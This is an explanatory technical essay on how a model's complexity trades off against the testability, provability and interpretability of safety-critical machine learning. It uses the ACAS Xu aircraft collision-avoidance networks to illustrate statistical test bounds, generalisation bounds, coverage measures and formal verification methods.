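# Architectural complexity against testability and interpretability in safety-critical machine learning

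## What is traded when a safety-critical model becomes more complex?

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function. Engineers choose its general form, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit a set of examples. Some models are small enough to write on an index card, while others contain billions of numbers. The choice between simple and complex models matters most in safety-critical systems, such as flight controls, car brakes, radiation therapy machines and reactor shutdown systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or do grave damage. A more complex model can often do a task that a simpler one cannot, but it may also be harder to test, to understand and to prove anything about.

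The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk by how often harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe once that risk falls below a level that society tolerates, which can be very low. For commercial jets, the fatality risk in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident. Good average performance is weak evidence about events that rare.

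### The parts of a neural network

Most of the complex models considered today are neural networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a toy network with one input, two middle neurons and one output. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The two middle neurons use the ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

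Suppose the input is x, all biases are zero, and the two middle neurons have weights 1 and −1, so they produce max(0, x) and max(0, −x). If the output neuron subtracts the second from the first, the network returns its input unchanged. For example, an input of 3 gives 3 − 0 = 3, and an input of −3 gives 0 − 3 = −3.

A layer is a row of neurons that take their values from the row before, and layers between the input and the output are hidden layers. Each connection between two neurons has a weight. The parameters are the numbers that training sets, which here are four weights and three biases. The architecture is everything that training does not change, namely the types of layers, their sizes and how they connect. Depth is useful only because of the activation function, since without it any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

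### ACAS Xu

Much of the research on proving properties of neural networks uses the same example, ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes in the position and speed of another aircraft and issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees a second. Its designers began with dynamic programming rather than machine learning. They scored each action in each situation by the outcomes it could lead to and stored the scores in a table.

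*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table of scores for choosing collision-avoidance advisories that needed hundreds of gigabytes. Reducing it by a factor of 180 still left 120 million situations and more than 2 gigabytes, while older certified avionics could have taken something under 120 megabytes. The researchers therefore looked for a function that would reproduce the scores from far fewer numbers, and they tried simple ones first. Linear regression had a typical error of 17.9, about the standard deviation of the scores, so it did hardly better than giving the average every time. Decision trees of up to 100 megabytes chose a different advisory from the table in over 6% of situations. A neural network with about 600,000 parameters differed in 2.02% and took up 2.4 megabytes. In 1.5 million simulated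 encounters, it also had fewer near-collisions than the table, 1.27 per 10,000 against 1.55.

The single network was 50 times slower than a table lookup. Julian and colleagues therefore divided the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine ranges of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. This removed the slowdown because only one network has to run in a given situation.

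The version that Katz and colleagues analysed has become a standard test for verification tools, and *MUC-G4* (2025), a study of compressed networks, still uses it. Each network has five inputs (distance, two angles and two speeds), five outputs (a score for each advisory, where the lowest is best) and 300 ReLU neurons. *Using Quantifier Elimination to Enhance the Safety Assurance of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes six hidden layers of equal size, so each has 50 neurons. Every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, which makes the parameters easy to count.

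| Step | Weights | Biases | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to first hidden layer | 5 × 50 | 50 | 300 |
| Between hidden layers, five times | 5 × 50 × 50 | 5 × 50 | 12,750 |
| Last hidden layer to outputs | 50 × 5 | 5 | 255 |
| Total | | | 13,305 |

(The networks in the 2018 paper are a little smaller, with 45 neurons to a layer and about 11,000 parameters, and there the highest score wins.)

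### Size, components and wiring

The figure of 13,305 describes the network's size, which is only one kind of model complexity. Size covers the number of parameters and the number and width of the layers.

Complexity can also refer to the kinds of components a model uses. The ReLU activation function consists of two straight pieces, whereas the older sigmoid function is a smooth curve that no finite number of straight pieces can reproduce exactly. A fully connected layer gives each connection its own weight, while a convolutional layer reuses one small set of weights across an image, so it covers many connections with few parameters.

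A network's complexity also depends on how its layers are connected. In the simplest networks, each layer passes values only to the next. A skip connection carries a layer's output past one or more layers to a later one. Recurrence feeds a layer's output back in at the next time step, so the result also depends on earlier inputs. Attention, the central mechanism in the transformers behind today's language models, uses the input itself to compute how strongly each part of it should influence each other part. ACAS Xu is a plain chain of fully connected ReLU layers with none of these features, and its complexity comes almost entirely from its size.

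People still tend to measure complexity by parameter count, which is reasonable within one family of designs. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2021) note in *Model Complexity of Deep Learning* that models of the same framework but different sizes can be compared using the same measure. There is often no such common measure across frameworks. For example, a decision tree is usually measured by its depth and number of leaves, but a neural network has no leaves and no depth in the same sense.

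Even for a single task, the parameter count can be misleading. The 45 ACAS Xu networks together have 45 × 13,305 = 598,725 parameters, almost exactly as many as the one large network they replaced. Yet each advisory now needs about a fiftieth of the computation, and a proof about the controller's response in a given situation has to cover only 300 neurons.

Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, takes the point to an extreme with a formula that has a single adjustable parameter, α:

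f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

Here x is the position of an item in the data (0, 1, 2 and so on) and τ is a constant that sets the precision. With the right α, the formula reproduces any dataset, such as a drawing of an animal, a recording of "Hello world" or small colour pictures. It can do this because α stores the whole dataset in its digits. A thousand data points at 8 bits each need an α of about 2,400 decimal digits, and increasing x by 1 shifts the next item to the front. This is the simplest possible model by parameter count, but it has learned nothing and is useless for predicting the next data point.

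The opposite case, many parameters and a simple function, is more common in practice. Hu and colleagues distinguish what an architecture could express from what a trained model does. The formula ax² + bx + c can describe a parabola, but if training sets a to zero, the result is a straight line. The toy network above uses seven parameters to return its input. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that this is typical of large networks and calls parameter counting a poor proxy for complexity. A polynomial of very high order will still fit a straight line to straight data if training penalises the higher terms more heavily, and Wilson cites evidence that larger networks, once trained, can often be stored in less memory than smaller ones. This is encouraging for generalisation, meaning performance on inputs outside the training data, but it doesn't resolve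 the other concerns about complexity, because a file that compresses well may still make no sense to a reader.

### Testing, proof and understanding

Engineers can gain confidence in a model in three ways. They can run it on many inputs and check the outputs. They can use formal verification to prove that it has a stated property for every input in a stated region. Or they can study the computation until they understand why it gives the outputs it does.

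Testing is the most widely usable method because it requires only that the model runs, but it can miss failures on inputs nobody tried. Julian and colleagues ran their final networks through 10 million simulated encounters and could have compared them with the table at all 120 million stored points. However, the inputs vary continuously, and a network can give a wrong output between two points where it is correct. They conclude that simulation cannot guarantee correct behaviour in every state.

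A proof can cover the inputs that tests miss. Katz and colleagues proved some properties of the ACAS Xu networks, for instance that certain networks never report "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead within a given range of conditions, and found inputs that violated others. But a proof covers only the property that someone has specified. Properties of the ACAS Xu networks are easier to specify than most because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. The National Academies ask how one would specify, in terms of pixels, that an image contains a car. A proof about a component can also leave the safety of the whole system unproven. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that an aircraft controlled by the networks avoids collisions from every starting position.

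Understanding a model can reveal faults that no one thought to test for or to state as a property. The National Academies describe a classifier that told bears from dogs largely by the snow in the background. If the test photographs have the same snow, the model scores well, and the fault shows only when someone checks which parts of the image the output depends on. An engineer can check this with an interpretable model, whose computation a person can follow, such as a short list of rules. The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards and which may not match what the model computed. Which of these an engineer needs depends on the purpose. *Interpretability requirements*, a guide by Ward from the University of York, contrasts projects that must explain an accident after the event with projects that cannot allow one and so need to predict the model's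 behaviour in advance.

A model can do well on one of the three kinds of assurance and badly on another. The ACAS Xu networks perform well in simulation and are small enough for some proofs, but nobody can work out a network's policy for avoiding aircraft by reading its 13,305 parameters. In the original table, anyone can look up a single entry and a computer can check them all, but 120 million entries are also too many for a reader to get an overview. A large vision network may pass extensive tests yet be too complex to verify by proof or understand by reading. Calling a complex model "harder to assure" is therefore too vague unless one specifies which kind of assurance has suffered.

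### Simple designs, and what learning changes

Safety engineers preferred simple designs long before they began discussing neural networks. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) held that "simplicity will be key" to achieving very high dependability at reasonable cost, and that testing alone would rarely provide enough evidence. It recommended supplementing testing with analysis, particularly arguments that a fault in one part of a system cannot affect another. Such arguments let engineers establish a property of the whole system by examining a small part of it.

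Neural networks fit this approach badly because they have no small piece to examine separately. When Julian and colleagues removed the weakest connections from their large network, a few per cent at a time, the advisories changed sporadically across the range of possible encounters. They had expected this because a weight in an early layer can affect every value in later layers.

Learning also removes engineers' ability to trace requirements to code, which conventional practice depends on. Engineers normally write down what a component must do, design it to those requirements, verify the result against them and trace each requirement to the code that meets it. They collect the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), from a project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the US aviation regulator,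 explains why tracing fails for a neural network. Engineers can extract every weight, but the weights do not describe the intended behaviour, so no one can trace them back to a requirement or show that the network contains no unintended function.

The training data stands in for the requirements. The National Academies point out that this specification is always incomplete, because no one can collect an example of every possible input. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, trace doubt about a safety argument to three sources: the task and its surroundings, the data, and the model, including its architecture and number of parameters. Choosing a simpler model reduces only the doubt that comes from the model. A short rule list trained on unrepresentative data is still wrong, although its errors may be easier to spot.

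ACAS Xu is also unusual because the table gives the desired output at 120 million points, whereas engineers have no such table for a pedestrian-detection network. Success with ACAS Xu therefore shows what is possible when the inputs are few and the desired behaviour is already known. It would be rash to expect the same of a camera system.

### The disputed question

One view is that added complexity makes a model more accurate but harder to assure. In AVSI's comparison of methods, for example, deep learning does better on speech, vision and language, while older kinds of model are easier to interpret because they are simpler and experts choose their inputs. Insisting on a simple model for such tasks may then make a system less safe, because a collision-avoidance system that gives worse advice is more dangerous, even if its engineers understand it well.

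Others reply that there is often no trade-off. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that for tables of meaningful variables, a carefully built interpretable model usually performs as well as an opaque one. Burton and Herd hold that performance is best when the model's complexity matches the task's, because a model that is too simple misses real patterns and one that is too complex can fit noise. Wilson would dispute the point about noise, since a large model trained with a preference for simple solutions need not overfit. If Wilson is right, overfitting is a weak reason to reject a complex model, and the case against one has to rest on the difficulty of testing it, proving its properties and understanding it.

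For ACAS Xu, the linear model failed outright, so the task did need a complex function. The largest decision trees that Julian and colleagues built were more accurate than the single large network. But they took up more than 100 megabytes, which defeated the purpose of compressing the system's lookup table, and nobody could have read one from end to end. The network's advantage over these trees was that it used less memory, and choosing it gave up little real interpretability.

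Much of the disagreement is about how often a simple model can match the accuracy of a complex one, and how hard a developer should look for such a model before using an opaque one. The answer is likely to differ between a table of patient records and a video feed. Developers can also combine the two approaches by running a complex model inside a simpler safety system that overrides it when its output leaves agreed limits.

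## How does complexity change what testing can show?

Measuring the average error rate of a model with a billion parameters takes no more tests than measuring that of a model with ten. This holds if engineers finish the model before testing it and use new inputs, drawn independently from the conditions it will meet in use. The precision of the measured error rate then depends on the number of tests, regardless of what is inside the model. Similarly, an opinion poll's margin of error depends on the number of people asked, however complicated their reasons for voting.

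Complexity affects what testing can show when engineers use the training data as evidence, or when they want to know how a model behaves on particular inputs rather than on average.

### Fresh test data

The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published the standard result in 1963. After n independent tests, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by ε or more is at most e^(−2nε²). If engineers will accept a probability δ of being wrong, the margin they must add to the measured rate is

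ε = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6, so one million tests give a margin of about 0.0015. A model that fails 2% of a million tests therefore has a true error rate below about 2.15%. The formula contains no term for the model, so the margin is the same for an ACAS Xu network and a large language model.

A margin of 0.0015 still allows 1,500 failures per million, which is far too coarse for most safety-critical uses. A sharper calculation is possible when the model passes every test, because a model with failure rate p passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a billion, this probability drops to 1% after about 4.6 billion tests, so showing a failure rate below one in a billion at 99% confidence takes that many passes without a failure. A single failure raises the requirement to about 6.6 billion tests. Even demonstrating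 the 2022 fatality risk of commercial jets, 0.11 per million flights, would take about 42 million flights without a failure.

Complexity indirectly affects whether anyone can run that many tests, because it can increase the time each one takes. A simulator that runs a small network a million times a second can complete 4.6 billion tests in 77 minutes, while a large model that runs ten times a second would need almost 15 years. Each test also needs a known right answer, which for photographs usually means labelling them by hand.

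The calculation also assumes that test inputs are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. Both conditions are easy to violate. Consecutive frames of a video are nearly identical, so a million frames from one drive provide far less evidence than a million independent tests. The National Academies note that learning theory generally assumes one fixed distribution and breaks down when the distribution changes, "as it inevitably does in real applications". More testing under the old conditions does not correct for such a change.

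Finally, the engineers must not use the test data to choose the model. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the flight-software company Daedalean, warns that evaluating several models on one test set can invalidate the guarantee. If the engineers list K candidate models in advance and keep the best, they can correct for the choice by replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(K/δ). With a thousand candidates and a million tests, the margin grows only from 0.0015 to 0.0024. If they instead study the failures, retrain the model and run the same tests again, no such simple correction exists, and they need new test data.

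### Guarantees from the training data

Training is an extreme case of this problem because it uses a single dataset to select one model from an enormous number of candidates. The model's error on that dataset is therefore likely to be lower than its error on new data. Correcting for the selection requires knowing how many different functions the architecture could have produced, so the formula depends on the architecture's complexity.

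EASA asks developers for this kind of guarantee in a concept paper, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Its objective LM-04 reads: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." A generalisation bound is a guarantee, at a stated confidence, on how far a model's error in use can exceed its measured error. (The paper is guidance, not law. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported the start of consultation on the agency's first regulatory proposal for AI.)

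The example in the paper goes back to 1971 work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. They measured a family of classifiers by what is now called its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side have a VC dimension of three. Three points in a triangle have eight possible labellings, and some line produces each of them. Any four points have at least one labelling that no line can produce. For example, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners of a square from the other pair.

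For n training examples and a VC dimension d, the bound in EASA's paper is

gap < √( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

The gap shrinks with more data and grows with a richer family of models. A linear classifier with ten inputs has 11 parameters, including its bias, and a VC dimension of 11. With a million training examples, the bound on the gap at 99% confidence is about 0.012, which is small enough for many purposes.

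Error guarantees are much weaker for neural networks. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) proves that the VC dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters in L layers grows roughly as W × L × log W. A network of ACAS Xu size has 13,305 parameters and seven layers of weights, which gives a VC dimension on the order of one million. This figure is only rough, because the theorem leaves a constant factor open and concerns networks with a yes-or-no output. Even with a hundred million training examples, the guarantee allows a gap of about 23 percentage points between training error and true error, so a network with a 2% training error is guaranteed only to have a true error of no more than 25%.

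The VC bound gives a much weaker guarantee than testing on fresh data. Under Hoeffding's formula, an engineer needs only 44 fresh tests to get a margin of 0.23. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 23,000 fresh tests, or about 124 billion training examples under the VC bound.

The VC dimension often rises with the number of parameters, but even a model with one parameter can have an infinite VC dimension. Boué's one-parameter formula does, because it can label any number of points in any way, so no amount of training data can guarantee its accuracy on new data.

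Fresh tests do much better, but other methods are still useful because labelled data is often scarce and every example kept for testing is one fewer for training. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the amount of data can also help developers choose a design before training. EASA wants developers to propose a bound and then check it against the test data.

EASA finds that bounds that depend on model complexity are often too large to be usable for large models such as neural networks, unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of training data. It leaves open the possibility that sharper bounds will become usable. For now, it allows bounds from the testing phase that do not depend on complexity, and notes that these require a large separate test set.

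*Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP Consortium, 2024), a study for EASA by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, applied several bounds on the generalisation gap to aviation models. The table gives the range of four of these bounds, calculated after training.

| Model | Parameters | Bounds on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu network | about 13,000 | 0.008 to 0.1 |
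| Detector of dents in aircraft | 7 million | 15 to 4,642 |
| Transcriber of air traffic control speech | 310 million | 7 to 16,425 |

The consortium classed the results for the two larger models as vacuous, meaning they rule out nothing useful. But the ACAS Xu bounds are tight, partly because the network is small and has plenty of training data (more than 13 million items per network, by the consortium's count). The choice of bound also matters, because even with that much data the VC formula would give a gap of about 0.5.

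Even a tight bound limits only the average error in the scores, while safety depends on which advisory is selected. The MLEAP Consortium points out that the scores of competing advisories may differ by only about 1%, so small errors can change the command. Most situations in the table also call for no manoeuvre, so the average error can be low even if mistakes are frequent in the rarer situations that require a turn. In the *MLEAP Final Report*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues recommend supplementing bounds with simulation, statistical tests and an analysis of individual errors.

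### Why large networks generalise anyway

Large networks usually perform much better on new data than the VC bound guarantees. The bound has to hold for every function the architecture can express, including those that only memorise the training set, but training on real data tends to find much better functions.

Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Escaping Parameter Space* that two networks with the same architecture can generalise very differently. They trained six-layer networks to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers, and added a penalty that pushed apart the network's internal representations of images with the same label. Accuracy on the training images stayed near 100%, but accuracy on new images fell towards 10%, the level expected from guessing. Without a strong penalty, the same architecture generalised. The VC dimension is identical in both cases, so any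 generalisation bound that depends only on the architecture and the amount of data must allow for the network that memorised, and is therefore too pessimistic about the one that generalised.

A larger network can even generalise better. Göring and colleagues also trained versions of the image classifier ResNet-18 at up to 32 times its basic width. Error on new images peaked near the width at which the network could just fit all its training data, then fell as the network grew wider, a pattern called double descent. The network's internal representations improved steadily with width, and the peak arose because the final layer used them poorly at the critical width. This fits Wilson's argument that a large model can be biased towards simple solutions. Shrinking a network to improve generalisation may therefore worsen it, although a smaller network may still be easier to verify.

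### Are newer bounds tight enough?

Newer bounds try to measure the trained model rather than everything its architecture could express. Compression bounds are the easiest to follow. Suppose an engineer can store a trained network in b bits. There are at most 2^b such networks, so the correction for choosing among K candidates applies, with K equal to 2^b:

gap ≤ √( (b · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

An ACAS Xu network with 32 bits per parameter takes up 425,760 bits. With a hundred million training examples, the bound based on this count gives a gap of 0.038, six times better than the VC bound. Storing each parameter in 8 bits halves the gap to 0.019. The guarantee then applies to the compressed network, so the engineer must check that compression has not reduced its accuracy. For a large network, the method works only if compression shrinks the file enormously.

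PAC-Bayes bounds use a different measure of simplicity. The developer fixes a probability distribution over possible weights before seeing the data, and training produces a second distribution, often by adding random noise to the final weights. The guarantee weakens as the second distribution gets further from the first. If small random changes to the weights do little harm, the second distribution can be broad, which helps keep the guarantee strong. However, the guarantee usually covers a network whose weights vary at random, whereas an engineer would normally install one with fixed weights.

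Göring and colleagues bound a network's error rate without measuring its weights. They take the values in the network's last hidden layer as coordinates and classify each new image by a vote among the nearest training images. Their bound adds three rates: how often this vote is wrong, how often it disagrees with the network, and how often the network disagrees with a copy trained on part of the data. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the measured rates were 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%. Allowances for sampling error brought the total to 12.4%.

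Their comparison with earlier work shows how far the field has come. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and MNIST consists of handwritten digits.

| Data | Type of bound | Error on test data | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PAC-Bayes, 2017 | about 2.5% | about 17% |
| MNIST | PAC-Bayes, 2021 | about 1.4% | about 2.3% |
| MNIST | Compression, 2022 | about 1% | 11.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Compression, 2022 | not given | about 58.2% |
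| CIFAR-10 | Nearest neighbours, 2026 | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Compression, 2022 | not given | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Nearest neighbours, 2026 | 19.4% | 44.6% |

The 2026 figures are for the best network in each case. For a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, the guaranteed upper bound on error was 99.3%, which is worthless. Its test error was 37.1%.

These are real advances, but an ordinary test still gives a tighter bound. The ResNet-50 has a 4.3% error on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, from which Hoeffding's formula gives a maximum true error of about 5.8% at 99% confidence. The newer bound is 12.4% at 95% confidence. The newer method is still useful for diagnosis, because the three rates indicate whether the weakness lies in the representation, the final layer or the stability of training.

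Language models are harder still. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bound on the internal features a model uses rather than on its weights. It measures the error in predicting the next piece of text in bits, with higher numbers being worse. GPT-2 Small, a small model, had a measured error of 7.37 bits. Its guaranteed maximum was 14.84, only slightly better than the 15.62 for random guessing. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound rose to 20.11, which is vacuous because it is worse than guessing. The larger Gemma-2B did better, with a bound of 13.60 against 17.97 for guessing.

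Some developers adjust only a language model's prompt, not its weights, which gives them far fewer options to choose from. Yet *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that the number of possible prompts is still large enough to make standard generalization bounds vacuous when data is scarce. An informative prior, a good advance guess about which prompts are likely to work, can tighten these bounds.

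At best, these results guarantee average error rates of a few per cent, far above a failure rate of one in a billion. Göring and colleagues warn that their bound does not certify robustness or the safety of a deployed system. Such bounds are reasonable for comparing designs or finding weaknesses, but not as the main evidence that a safety-critical model is safe.

### What one test shows about nearby inputs

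An engineer can't tell from an average error rate whether the model works for a particular untested input. For example, the MLEAP Consortium plotted the advisories of one ACAS Xu network for two drones flying towards each other at the same height. Most of the advisories made sense, but for some positions far away and to the right, the network gave a sharp turn where the original table gave a gentle left turn.

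To extend a test result to nearby inputs, an engineer needs a limit on how quickly the model's output can change. The Lipschitz constant, L, sets this limit: if the input moves by a distance r, the output changes by at most L × r. Here the output is the margin, which is the correct answer's score minus the score of its closest rival. If the model passes a test with a margin of m, it will give the same answer for every input less than m/L away from the tested one.

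Depth matters because each layer can magnify the change it receives from the layer before. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which it can do this, and a ReLU never magnifies a change. A network with six layers of norm 2 therefore has a Lipschitz constant L of at most 2⁶ = 64.

Suppose the model has five inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and distance is the largest change in any one input. If every test passes with a margin of 1, each covers a cube 1/32 wide (a radius of 1/64). It takes 32 cubes to span each input, and 32⁵, about 34 million, to fill the space. With one layer of norm 2, the same margin gives a radius of 1/2, so a single test in the middle covers the whole space.

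| Layers of norm 2 | Largest possible L | Radius covered by a pass | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 32 |
| 3 | 8 | 1/8 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 16 | 1/16 | 32,768 |
| 5 | 32 | 1/32 | 1,048,576 |
| 6 | 64 | 1/64 | 33,554,432 |

This worst case assumes that every layer magnifies the same change by the maximum amount, which rarely happens, so the true L may be far below 64. If every layer has a norm of 1 or less, the product of the norms never exceeds 1, however many layers there are. But training without any constraint can produce norms well above 2. Some tests will also pass with a margin much smaller than 1, especially near the boundary between two advisories. The margin falls to zero at the boundary, so no finite set of tests can cover the whole space in this way.

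The number of inputs matters even more than the depth. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so the same six layers would require 32⁷⁸⁴ tests, a number with more than a thousand digits. Tests can therefore realistically cover the input space only for models with a handful of inputs. Formal verification can sometimes check a whole region of it in a single calculation.

### Code coverage and neuron coverage

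Engineers test conventional software by checking how much of the program their tests have exercised, rather than by trying every input. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires a strict form of this check, called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), for the most critical programs. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If an alarm sounds when the aircraft is low and its landing gear is up, three tests suffice: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. If tests based on the requirements leave some code unexercised, either a test is missing or the program contains code that no requirement covers.

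Code coverage works for conventional software because programmers express different behaviours in different pieces of code. A neural network runs the same code for every input. In an ACAS Xu network, that code includes 300 ReLU checks for whether a sum is positive, and a single test covers both outcomes if some sums are positive and others negative. The network's behaviour lies in its weights, which code coverage doesn't measure, so a good network and one with random weights would get the same score.

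Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage as an alternative in *DeepXplore*. It is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. They found that a few inputs could run all of a network's code while activating only a minority of its neurons. Later measures were stricter. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) divided each neuron's output range into sections and counted how many the tests reached. Other researchers adapted MC/DC to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers.

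The analogy with code coverage is imperfect because a neuron rarely has a separate function the way a line of code does. An unexecuted line may contain a fault that no test so far could have revealed, but a network can go wrong through an unusual combination of neurons that have all been active before. In principle, two tests could turn each of the 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network on and off once. But those neurons have 2³⁰⁰ conceivable on-off combinations, although the network's structure rules out most of them.

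Experiments support these doubts and show that a high neuron-coverage score is poor evidence that a test set is thorough. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that earlier successes at finding faults probably came from the deliberate search for troublesome inputs rather than from high coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated test inputs with and without an incentive to increase coverage. Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, less natural inputs, and outputs that clustered more heavily in particular classes.

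More recent measures compare a test with the training data instead of counting active neurons. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2019) introduced surprise adequacy, which measures how much a new input's pattern of activity differs from the patterns seen in training. A good test set should include inputs ranging from familiar to surprising. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2023) measured how the outputs of a whole layer vary together, and reported that their score tracked the diversity of a test set better than neuron-based criteria did. Diversity is a more plausible goal than neuron coverage, but a diverse test set does not show that a model is safe.

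Simpler methods may be just as good at finding errors. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, used 32,200 trained models to compare ways of deciding which inputs to examine first. Methods based on the uncertainty in the model's output beat neuron coverage and surprise measures. The simplest of these methods picks the inputs where the model gives its top answer the lowest probability, and it did as well as more elaborate ones. It needs no access to the network's internals, so the number of layers doesn't matter. But it can miss errors that the model makes with high confidence, and the inputs it selects are not a random sample, so engineers cannot use the results from those inputs directly in Hoeffding's formula to estimate a failure rate.

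## Why do more neurons and layers make proofs harder?

To verify a neural network formally, an engineer specifies a region of inputs and a set of safe outputs, then proves that no input in the region gives an unsafe output. In the ACAS Xu property about an intruder directly ahead, the safe outputs are the four turn advisories. For an image classifier, the region is usually one photograph and every version of it in which each pixel changes by no more than a small amount, and the safe outputs are those that keep the correct label. Researchers call this property local robustness.

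A verifier is a program for proving or disproving such claims. It may find a proof or a counterexample (an input in the region with an unsafe output), or it may stop without an answer. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, distinguishes verifiers by the answers they guarantee. A sound verifier reports that a property holds only if it does. A verifier that is also complete will answer every question correctly, given enough time and memory. Incomplete verifiers are usually sound and often much faster, but they may answer "unknown" about a true property.

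### A two-neuron example

Suppose the property to prove is that the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) never outputs more than 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. One of the two neurons is always zero, so y is the absolute value of x, and the true maximum of y is 1.

The simplest verifier uses interval arithmetic, which computes the lowest and highest possible values of each neuron in the network. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The sum could reach 2 only if x were both 1 and −1, but interval arithmetic doesn't record that both neurons depend on the same x.

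Splitting the problem in two fixes this. If x is between 0 and 1, the second neuron is off and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron is off and y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover the whole region, so the property holds.

A verifier can also avoid the loss by using straight lines as bounds. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1, with no splitting. Most of the strongest current verifiers propagate linear bounds of this kind. But a line fits a ReLU imperfectly. At x = 0, the first line is at 1/2 while the ReLU is at 0. Later layers scale such gaps and add them up.

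### How depth makes it worse

A small change to the example turns it into a block that can be repeated:

t → 2·ReLU(t) + 2·ReLU(−t) − 1

If t is between −1 and 1, so is the result, so a chain of these blocks stays within that range however long it is. Interval arithmetic gives a much wider range, because it introduces the same error in every block and each block doubles the error from earlier ones.

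| Blocks | Neurons | True maximum | Interval bound | Straight pieces in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | 15 | 8 |
| 6 | 12 | 1 | 127 | 64 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 | 2,047 | 1,024 |

The last column shows that depth also increases the number of straight pieces in the function's graph. Each block doubles that number by folding the range in half. Twenty neurons in a single layer with one input could produce at most 21 pieces, but in ten layers they produce 1,024. A verifier that handles each piece separately then has 1,024 cases to check.

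(Linear bounds happen to keep the maximum at 1 throughout this chain, because the lines cancel in every block. In a trained network they rarely cancel so neatly.)

### Branch and bound

Complete verifiers usually combine bounds with splitting, a method called branch and bound. A ReLU neuron is stable if its input stays positive, or stays negative, throughout the region. It then either passes its input through unchanged or always outputs zero, so it causes no difficulty. An unstable neuron's input can be positive or negative within the region.

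The verifier first computes bounds on the output. If they prove the property, it stops. Otherwise, it picks an unstable neuron and creates two subproblems, one with the neuron on and one with it off. It computes new bounds for each, which are tighter because one more neuron is fixed, and keeps splitting wherever the bounds still don't prove the property. Once it has fixed every neuron, the network is linear within that case, and a standard method called linear programming can determine exactly whether the property holds.

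With k unstable neurons, there can be up to 2^k cases, or about a million for 20 neurons. The number is usually far smaller, because once a bound proves the property for one case, the verifier doesn't need to split that case further. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how verifiers also deduce tighter bounds on individual neurons, which can show that some are stable and need no split.

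More neurons make proofs harder because more of them may be unstable. Adding layers loosens the bounds, so the verifier settles fewer cases early and treats some stable neurons as unstable. For example, if a neuron's input actually ranges from −2 to −0.1 but the verifier can only show that it lies between −5 and 3, the verifier may have to split on that neuron unnecessarily.

A verifier can split the input region instead of the neurons. This is practical for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network but rarely for the 3,072 values in a small colour photograph, as with covering the input space by tests.

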